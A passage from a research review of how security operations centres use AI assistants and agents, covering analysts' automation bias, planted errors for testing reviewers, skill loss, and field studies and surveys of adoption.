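In the phishing task, the assistant gave a definite answer about half the time, and the odds that a participant followed it were nearly five times as high for those answers as for hedged ones. A firm tone is weak evidence that the verdict is right, because a developer can make an LLM sound more certain by changing a line of its instructions.

Kramer and others' experiment on incident summaries involved 18 professional analysts. According to Banstola and colleagues, the summaries the analysts wrote with an LLM's help took less effort and were more readable and consistent. This supports using an LLM to draft reports, but it is weaker evidence that analysts notice what a draft omits, because a summary can be readable and consistent even if it leaves out the most important computer in the incident.

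Vendors have paid for larger trials. Microsoft tested its assistant, Security Copilot, in two randomised trials. It reported that novices who used the assistant in 2023 were 26% faster and 44% more accurate, while experienced professionals in a later trial were 22% faster and 7% more accurate. In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance published a benchmark commissioned by Dropzone AI, which sells an AI agent for investigating alerts. The benchmark compared 148 analysts who investigated two alerts with or without the agent. Those with the agent were 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate.

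These trials are good evidence that AI can help people do set tasks quickly. They are much less useful for judging oversight, because an average gain in accuracy can hide how people respond to errors. If an analyst is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, she can gain 20 percentage points by accepting everything it says. Her relative self-reliance would then be zero, and she would catch none of the AI's errors. The smaller gain among experienced professionals may only mean that they had less room to improve. A trial could show how well people catch errors, with little extra work, by including some tasks on which the AI gives wrong advice and reporting those results separately.

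### Automation bias in other fields

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough scrutiny. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. The second error is more dangerous for a security operations center (SOC), because it includes every attack whose alert the AI closes.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists automation bias among the risks to human autonomy and cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. People corrected fewer errors when each correction took extra effort, and when they had a favourable view of AI. Many triage screens also make it harder to correct the AI than to agree with it, because an analyst can often accept a verdict with one click but has to write a justification to reject it.

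Training may offer some protection. In Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), *What is Human in Judgment?*, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took a test that an earlier study had given to the public in nine countries. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had been to university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

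In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. In a statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimated rates were 8% and 18%. Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but just as averse to algorithms.

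The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues describe the counts as covering only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should be about 1,560 trials with AI advice from the public and 524 from the cadets before any exclusions. The reported counts, 1,592 and 516, are close to those totals, so they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, someone who was right from the start, heard the AI agree and changed nothing would count as having rejected correct advice, and the 45% would be weak evidence of aversion.

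The difference in automation bias is more reliable, because a switch to wrong advice can't be an artifact of how responses were counted, but its cause is less clear. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which might explain the difference, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, which is about what guessing would achieve. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but it could not adjust for every other difference between cadets in 2025 and students who answered an online survey in 2022.

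The cadets switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of trials) as when told that testing was incomplete (4.6%). The researchers varied this label separately from the correctness of the advice, so the advice was no better when it was labelled as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as good calibration, which it would be if testing improved the advice. In this experiment, the cadets were trusting a description, as a SOC does when it relies on a vendor's accuracy figure without running its own test.

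Ziadeh and Knoche give some reason to think that analysts would do better than most volunteers. Nine of the studies they reviewed found automation bias and four did not. Much of the evidence for the bias came from crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two other studies tested experts on work unlike their own. Three studies of experts doing their own kind of task found much weaker bias, and the four that found none also tested experts on familiar tasks.

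SOC analysts judging alerts are experts doing their own work, and they have a reason to care about getting the answer right. The weaker bias in those studies is therefore probably a better guide to their behaviour than the results from studies using hotel reviews or aircraft silhouettes. But this comparison rests on only seven studies, which differ in many ways.

The conditions of triage can also increase analysts' reliance on AI. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on it more when a case involves many variables, when the evidence conflicts, and when long searches through text or images have tired them. Tired people may look only at what the AI has highlighted. Analysts in a SOC are likely to face these conditions at the end of a night shift. Even an expert may lack the knowledge a particular alert requires, since few analysts know every system in a large organisation. An analyst who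 catches errors in the first hour of a shift, on the systems she knows best, may not catch them at the same rate in the eighth hour or on less familiar systems.

### Judging before seeing the advice

If people anchor on the AI's verdict, one remedy is to hide it until they have reached their own. Ziadeh and Knoche cite several studies in which people who formed a view first used AI more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Buçinca and others on "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt quick, automatic acceptance of AI advice. Participants had to decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These features reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best.

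Ashktorab and colleagues, most of whom work for IBM, tested the idea by having 34 people each complete eight tasks, using an LLM to write answers to questions about staff benefits. Some of the LLM's drafts contained invented facts. The answers were better overall when features made people write their own answer first, read the source document first or highlight the relevant text, but these features did not reliably offset the harm from the invented facts. Some people wrote a correct answer and then pasted the LLM's text after it, even when the two conflicted.

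Analysts who write incident reports with an LLM could make the same mistake. An analyst might note that a login was legitimate and then attach an AI summary that describes it as an intrusion. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer works best when the analyst has to choose one verdict, because then she can't keep both her own and the AI's.

The larger problem is that an analyst who investigates every alert before seeing the AI's verdict saves no time. A team can still do this for a sample. At three minutes each, judging 100 alerts a day this way would take about five hours and would give the team a running estimate of both ratios for each kind of alert. The team should choose alerts on which the AI and the analysts are likely to disagree, because the ratios can only be estimated from disagreements, and a random 100 would be nearly all harmless alerts that everyone gets right.

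For serious actions, the team could always require an analyst to judge the evidence before she sees the agent's recommendation. If the agent proposes to isolate 10 servers a week, this adds little work. The exception is an attack in progress, when the delay may do more harm than the extra accuracy prevents.

### Planted errors

Reviewers get little practice at catching wrong closures because there are so few. An analyst who rechecks 200 of the illustrative AI's closures a day would find a missed attack about once every 20 days. After weeks of finding nothing, she has reason to skim. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. So as an AI improves, its reviewers may catch a smaller share of its remaining errors, and the earlier table would then overstate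 how well review works for a very accurate AI.

A team can counter this by planting errors. It takes records of a staged attack, attaches a "harmless" verdict, and adds the alert to those awaiting review. Airport security does something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Two planted alerts a day would give the analyst something to find on every shift and show whether she finds it.

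A SOC that relies on both AI and human reviewers needs planted alerts to test the reviewers, as well as the planted attacks described earlier to test the AI. Measuring one reviewer's accuracy takes a fair number of cases. If she catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her observed rate is 80%, but her true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish her from a reviewer who catches only half of the errors, but not from one who catches nine in ten. The team should also plant some correct verdicts that look doubtful, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by overturning everything.

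Planting errors has risks. Someone has to withdraw the planted alerts before anyone acts on them, and analysts may resent being tested or begin to distrust the AI because of errors it never made. Telling them in advance that some errors are planted would help prevent this distrust. None of the security experiments described here tested planted errors on analysts over weeks of ordinary work, so the support for the method comes from reasoning and from practice elsewhere.

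### Training and feedback

Teaching people about AI's weaknesses doesn't help everyone equally. *Knowing About Knowing*, an experiment with 249 people, found that those who overestimated their own performance tended to reject good advice. A tutorial showing that the AI could be wrong helped them assess themselves and rely on the advice more appropriately, but it could make matters worse for people who had underestimated themselves. A confident senior analyst may therefore need to see cases in which the AI was right and she was wrong, while a nervous new recruit may need to see cases in which he was right and the AI was wrong.

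Measuring each analyst's relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would show what training they need. An analyst with 30% AI reliance and 95% self-reliance is ignoring useful advice, while one with 95% AI reliance and 30% self-reliance is accepting almost everything. A team that measured only final accuracy might be unable to tell them apart and give both the same training.

Analysts seldom learn from daily work that they wrongly approved closing an alert, so feedback has to come from cases with known answers. If the team plants errors in the AI's advice, it can immediately tell an analyst what she missed and which record would have revealed it.

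No remedy has a strong enough record to be adopted without testing. Among the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, seven found that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found that it made reliance worse, and six found no clear effect. The interventions varied widely, so these numbers don't show which ones to choose. A SOC that changes its review screen or its training should measure reliance before and after, because the change could easily do harm.

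### Loss of skill

A reviewer can catch an AI's errors only if she could have judged the alert herself, and she may lose that ability if the AI does most of the judging. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or busier clinics may explain part of the fall. Still, these were experienced doctors doing their usual work, and the change appeared within months.

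Tariq and colleagues' results were more hopeful. Participants who started the phishing task with the assistant and then worked alone kept improving, and 40% of those in the intrusion task said they had learned something significant. The two findings are compatible, because a novice may well learn from questioning an LLM about an unfamiliar task, while an expert who stops practising may get worse. The phishing task was only six emails long, so it shows at most that people picked up a few tips, not what they could do after a year of leaving the work to AI.

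Both effects could occur in a SOC. New analysts traditionally learn by triaging ordinary alerts, most of them harmless. At Banstola and colleagues' university, students train in the SOC for a year or two. Triage is tedious, but it teaches them what normal activity looks like in that organisation, such as which department runs unusual software and which server always reconnects at midnight. AI often lacks this knowledge. If AI closes the ordinary alerts, future reviewers may lack it too, and would then be likely to make the same mistakes as the AI.

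The loss of skill would be hard to see while the AI was working. Accuracy might even rise, since the AI would handle most alerts well. The loss would become obvious when the AI failed or attackers fooled it, and the team had to take over alerts it no longer knew how to assess.

Regular practice without AI is the natural precaution against losing skill. Pilots practise flying by hand, and analysts could triage part of the queue without AI. A team whose analysts already judge 100 alerts a day before seeing the AI's verdict gets this practice with no extra work, if it rotates the task. Junior analysts should probably do more than their share, since they have the most to learn, and a senior colleague should check their answers, since agreement with the AI would not prove them right. How much practice is enough is unknown, but a team could find out by testing its analysts without AI on the same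 kinds of staged attack every few months, and increasing the practice if they begin to catch fewer of the attacks.

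## How security teams came to use or reject AI tools

Most of the security teams that researchers have studied closely used AI for only some tasks. They used it to write, summarise and look things up, but made most judgements themselves. Many of the failures that discouraged them happened because the AI lacked records or local knowledge, so it can be hard to tell whether distrust or poor technical integration limited adoption.

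### What practitioners accept and reject

Thurner and colleagues had each of their 25 interviewees list possible uses for LLMs on a virtual whiteboard, rank them by impact and feasibility, draw an ideal workflow, and then argue against it. The interviewees named 15 uses in total, including some they had tried and some they had only imagined. The table lists the main ones.

| Use | Typical view | Example or reason |
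|---|---|---|
| Summarising threat intelligence | Helpful, according to almost everyone | Nobody can read it all |
| Writing incident reports | Helpful and feasible | One SOC moved from a trial to production use during the study |
| Explaining unfamiliar logs | Helpful, especially under time pressure | Given the manual, an LLM made sense of a wireless controller's log |
| Training new staff | Helpful where tried | One company's assistant writes its own training material |
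| Writing detection rules and searches | Mixed | General-purpose models lacked knowledge of the products |
| Triage | Welcome as advice, not as automation | One trial produced answers too generic for customers' systems |
| Responding to attacks | Disputed | Some feared wrong actions, others slow ones |
| Detecting attacks in logs | Mostly rejected | LLMs are unpredictable and logs are huge |

One objection to using LLMs for detection was that they may answer the same question differently on different days. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," said one interviewee, who tests the organisation's systems by attacking them. A conventional rule fires whenever its conditions hold, so an engineer can work out why it missed something and correct it. The other objection was cost, because a SOC may log millions of events a day. Cost matters less if simpler software first picks out the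 few events worth sending to an LLM.

The main complaint about using LLMs to analyse incidents was that they lacked information about the organisation. One manager's LLM kept flagging backups as data theft because they were large encrypted transfers that ran at night.

One analyst considered automatic responses too risky. Another argued that delay was the greater risk, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the work on "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time. Managers generally stressed automation, while analysts stressed checking by hand, much as in Exabeam's survey.

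### From false positives to missed attacks

In most earlier studies of SOCs, practitioners complained mainly about false positives, but Thurner and colleagues' interviewees worried more about missed attacks. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." When asked to rate five risks, the interviewees rated over-reliance the most serious in almost every interview, ahead of hallucination.

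This change makes sense once people hand decisions over, because nobody investigates an alert after an analyst accepts an LLM's classification of it as harmless. One manager expected people to hand over decisions gradually. They would find that the LLM worked, skip one review because it was easier, then skip more, until the LLM was making decisions without anyone noticing. A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check its output.

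Most interviewees wanted LLMs to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. This makes sense because a missed threat can do more harm than a false alarm, but it would bring back some of the work that teams hope LLMs will remove. Some interviewees thought that only experts reliably notice an LLM's mistakes, which is a problem if junior staff have the most to gain from using LLMs.

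Many were nevertheless keen to adopt LLMs because they felt they had to keep up with competitors and attackers. "The pressure to adopt is immense," said an engineer at a large service provider. A SOC can therefore expand its use of AI while its analysts stay as doubtful as before, so adoption figures are a poor measure of trust.

Almost all of the 25 interviewees mentioned one safeguard, retrieval, in which software finds relevant records and adds them to the LLM's prompt, but only one reported using it. Almost all agreed that hosting models in-house would prevent data leaks, but 19 used commercial cloud services at work.

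The study provides little evidence about people who reject AI outright, because Thurner and colleagues accepted only practitioners who had used LLMs and turned away three who had not. They also asked participants for an ideal workflow that included an LLM, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

### Earlier interviews and a record of use

Managers had been more hopeful about detection two years earlier. For *Navigating Autonomy* (2024), Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 security experts, most of them security chiefs, between November 2023 and January 2024. The experts said spotting anomalies was among the tasks they most wanted AI to do, and they gave continuous monitoring as one example of work it could do with no human involvement.

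Roch and colleagues asked about AI in general, including the anomaly-detection software that SOCs already used, whereas Thurner and colleagues asked mainly about general-purpose LLMs. Roch's experts were also mostly managers, and for most daily tasks they were imagining tools they had not used. The difference between the two sets of findings therefore doesn't show that practitioners lost trust in AI between the studies.

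Both groups included people who wanted the same input to produce the same answer every time, and both complained that AI lacks knowledge of the company. Roch's experts expected to build trust in an AI as they would in a new employee, by giving it minor tasks and watching the results. But one expert's organisation had tested an AI tool that performed poorly, which discouraged the expert from using AI for security at all.

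Records of use are less distorted by wishful thinking than interviews are. Singh and colleagues collected 3,090 queries from 45 analysts at one SOC over ten months. Analysts averaged about 69 queries each, or fewer than two a week, although some surely asked far more than others. According to Thurner and colleagues, 31% of the queries were about understanding commands, and 93% matched established cybersecurity skills, so the analysts were using a general-purpose model for specialised work.

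The logs do not show why analysts rarely asked the LLM for verdicts. They may not have trusted it to decide, or they may have seen no point in asking, because an analyst who has to paste in every log and device record has done much of the investigation before the LLM can answer.

### Three tools built with a company's analysts

Hahn and colleagues placed two doctoral researchers in the SOC of a multinational company for six months in 2025. Everyone worked remotely, so the researchers began by watching analysts over video calls and shared screens. An insider vouched for them, and mentioning this person's name was often enough to get a request approved.

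The researchers built three tools for work the team found tedious. A query builder turned plain-language requests into SIEM searches. An asset tool looked for computers that had stopped reporting to the company's monitoring platform and drafted emails to their owners. A root-cause tool turned the logs from an incident into a report on what happened and why.

Company rules required confidential data to stay in-house, and the researchers could use only part of one graphics processor, so they settled on a small model, Mistral 7B. They tested four models on five requests. On one request, only the largest model chose the right tool, but on another it ran for over 20 minutes before the researchers stopped it.

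The first query builder was poorly received. The researchers had given it examples from the software vendor's website and one from their own work on an alert, and its output was poor unless it drew on their own example. It also could not read the alert an analyst was working on, so it filled in generic or invented values. The vendor's own AI query builder had a similar weakness because it could not access some of the company's important logs.

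The researchers added a box for pasting in logs and asked analysts for examples of real searches. The analysts were busy and responded slowly until the SOC's director told them to contribute. They then reported using the tool more often and finding it less disruptive. The better examples probably helped, and the director's evident interest may have helped too.

Company policy limited the asset tool. The task was so repetitive that the tool saved little work unless the LLM could fetch the records itself, which the company's AI governance team had not approved. The researchers drew up a proposal with security controls but never got approval. Analysts kept using the tool by supplying the data manually.

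The researchers building the root-cause tool had few past reports to learn from because the company usually wrote formal ones only after severe incidents. They instructed the LLM to flag details missing from the data instead of guessing them. Analysts tried the tool on real incidents, and the researchers revised it after each trial. By the second demonstration, analysts found its suggestions more relevant and said it saved time.

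Hahn and colleagues judged adoption by what they observed and what analysts told them, including in conversations after the placement ended. They do not report how often anyone used the tools or how often the output was correct. One analyst said, "I don't use this tool everyday," but turned to it when needed. Another, a new recruit, used the root-cause tool regularly and began investigations with it. This counts as adoption, but a recruit who reads the AI's account first may find it harder to notice its mistakes.

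### An agent in a university's SOC

Banstola and colleagues have firmer evidence of adoption because they counted tickets. The two researchers who worked shifts at the university first used their agent on their own tickets and revised it until they were comfortable relying on its output. On 29 April 2026 they began offering it to experienced analysts, who seemed less likely to overlook its mistakes. Use grew after the researchers added the screenshots, and the agent handled 48% of the SOC's tickets over the last four weeks measured.

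Three analysts accounted for 100 of the 108 tickets that the researchers studied in detail. The agent's share in any week therefore depended heavily on who was on shift, and the growth reflects a few people's habits more than those of the whole SOC.

Analysts could also rewrite the agent's standing instructions, which set the order of its lookups, when to drop a line of inquiry, and how to lay out its reports. Banstola and colleagues used a text-similarity score to measure how much of each draft remained in the report the analyst filed. Even a report the analyst wrote from scratch scores about 50% on this measure.

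| Instructions the agent followed | Tickets | Median similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 70% |
| Revised default, with a new report layout | 15 | 94% |
| Written by the analyst | 55 | 98% |

The analysts who wrote instructions were probably the keenest users, so the instructions may not be the only reason they kept more of the drafts. The revised default changed only the layout, yet analysts kept nearly as much of its drafts as of those written with instructions. This is weak evidence, from only 15 tickets, but it suggests that analysts who kept a whole draft often approved of its format as much as its analysis.

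Analysts rarely challenged the agent, and on 91 of the 108 tickets they sent it nothing after the opening request. One analyst asked the agent where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered that the agent had made it up. The address appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup.

The three main users thought the agent saved them a third to a half of their time, and by the end one of them said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Two of them closed tickets faster with it than they estimated they had by hand, but those estimates came from memory, and the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent.

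Neither this study nor Hahn and colleagues' can show how often the same approach would succeed elsewhere. Each took place in a single SOC willing to admit researchers, who learned the work, built tools to fit it and responded to complaints. Few vendors could give a customer that much attention. Without a similar SOC for comparison, neither study can separate the effect of the tools from the effect of having the researchers there, or show that the SOC caught more attacks. The studies also have two authors in common, Daniel Lende and Xinming Ou, so they are not fully independent tests of the method.

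Other teams that built their own AI tools have had less success. In a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, 46% of the teams that had built their own tools had since scrapped or replaced them (Kohgadai, 2026, *State of AI in the SOC 2026*). Prophet Security, which published the survey, benefits if teams buy its AI agents instead of building their own, but the figure is still a reason not to generalise from two successes.

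### When poor integration looks like distrust

Thurner and colleagues' interviewees blamed their own SOCs more than the models. About half attributed unreliable output to missing context, and one engineer cited "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data". Another said many customers had bought security products that worked badly together, weren't configured properly, or had never even been switched on.

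These accounts are fairly credible, since people have little reason to invent faults in their own organisations. But the participants were experts on SOCs rather than LLMs, and one daily user admitted not fully understanding what an LLM does. Context is also only a partial remedy. In Canale's simulated company, tables of people and devices helped, but most attacks still got through.

The field studies and interviews allow a closer look at what was missing in particular cases.

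| Study | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Thurner and colleagues | An LLM flagged nightly backups as theft | The backup schedule |
| Hahn and colleagues | The query builder invented values | The log behind the alert |
| Hahn and colleagues | The asset tool could not fetch records | Permission |
| Banstola and colleagues | The agent was undecided about 15 network tunnels | The knowledge that students often set them up |
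| Banstola and colleagues | Analysts would not accept correct lookups | Proof they could see |
| Banstola and colleagues | The agent treated a malware sample cited in an alert as present on the computer | Nothing, as it misread the alert |

A practitioner who had met almost any of these problems could reasonably say in a survey that she does not trust AI decisions. Better access to data would have solved the problems with the backups and the invented values, but it would have helped with the tunnels only after someone wrote down what the analysts knew about students. The screenshots gave the agent no new information and changed none of its verdicts, so apart from the convenience of having them ready to file, they helped mainly by reducing distrust. The analyst was right to distrust the verdict on the malware sample.

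A team can often find out why its analysts reject an AI tool's verdicts by rerunning the rejected cases with the records the AI lacked. If a wrong verdict becomes right, the problem was integration. If the original verdict was right, the analysts needed better evidence or more experience with the AI. If the verdict is still wrong, their distrust is justified.

The university's tickets allow a rough version of this test. The agent and the analyst reached different verdicts on 36 tickets. On 15 of them, the agent was uncertain because it did not know that tunnels were ordinary there. On seven others, the agent judged the activity malicious and the analyst judged it benign. One of those seven was the misread malware alert, and the other six were judgement calls, most of them about how much an address's clean reputation should count against a match with a known attack pattern. More data might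 not have settled those six, because the agent and the analyst had read the same evidence and weighed it differently. Banstola and colleagues do not break down the causes of the remaining 14.

Distrust can also look like poor integration. The asset tool lacked a connection because the governance team had not agreed to let an LLM query internal systems by itself. A survey respondent might well call that an integration problem, although the connection was technically feasible and the obstacle was caution about what the LLM might do.

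The two problems may also make each other worse. An organisation that distrusts an AI might withhold its records, the AI would make worse decisions without them, and its mistakes would reinforce the distrust. None of these studies measured how often this happens, but Thurner and colleagues' interviewees described conditions that could lead to it. All but one distrusted the companies that provide LLMs, and one worked under a policy that limits what data staff may give an LLM.

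Trust and technical integration are therefore separate barriers, but people may describe them in the same way. This makes any survey that ranks one above the other less reliable. In the SANS AI survey, for example, some of the 40% who named trust may have been using AI that lacked the records it needed.

### In use, but outside the workflow

The interviewees' view of readiness implies that many SOCs use AI without having worked out how it fits into their work. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) offers some support for this. Of the 444 security operations workers surveyed, 79% use AI or machine learning, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% outside one. Horizon3.ai, which sells automated security testing, sponsored the report.

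Crowley calls this a gap between adoption and integration, and considers the problem organisational rather than technical. By integration he means giving AI a place in working procedures, which is only part of technical integration. An agent may have access to every log but no agreed role. A team may also have a written procedure for pasting alerts into a chatbot that has no access to other data.

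The 43% figure is also poor evidence of distrust. Some teams may leave AI out of the workflow because they doubt it, but others may not have written the procedure yet. Crowley is more worried about too much trust, because analysts working without agreed checks may accept a polished answer they lack the expertise to challenge.

Teams that use AI do not always get much from it. For its 2026 maturity report, SOC-CMM, which publishes a model that security operations centers (SOCs) use to assess themselves, surveyed roughly 200 SOCs between late January and mid-March. According to The Hacker News (2026), about 10% said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% good value, and 71% some value or none.

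Combining "some" with "none" makes the result hard to interpret, because only a team that gets some value from AI has a reason to keep it. Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) describes a survey of 500 security professionals in which 97% reported positive outcomes from AI. Rapid7, which sells security operations products, commissioned the survey from the research firm Omdia. The two surveys may not conflict, since a team that uses AI only to draft reports could truthfully report both a positive outcome and no more than some value.

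SOC-CMM's results also bear on readiness. According to a summary by Cybersensus, 65% of the SOCs used AI without customising it, and these SOCs reported the least value. In-house, outsourced and mixed SOCs gave almost the same answers about value, so the type of SOC does not seem to explain the disappointing results. Complaints about a lack of best practices rose by 17% in a year, while complaints about budgets and management support fell. SOC-CMM's *SOC Maturity Report 2026 outcomes* (2026), a forum post introducing the report, cautions that its comparisons with the previous year are still "relatively short term".

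Crowley found that only 38% used vendors' AI products without customising them, so the two surveys probably defined customisation differently or sampled different kinds of SOC. SANS (2025) reported 42% a year earlier, but the difference is too small to count as a trend.

The link between customisation and value fits the query builder's improvement when analysts supplied their own examples. But a well-run SOC is more likely both to customise its AI and to have accurate asset records and written procedures for the AI to use. Customisation may therefore be partly a sign that a SOC is ready to use AI, and a SOC with poor records might gain little by paying to customise.
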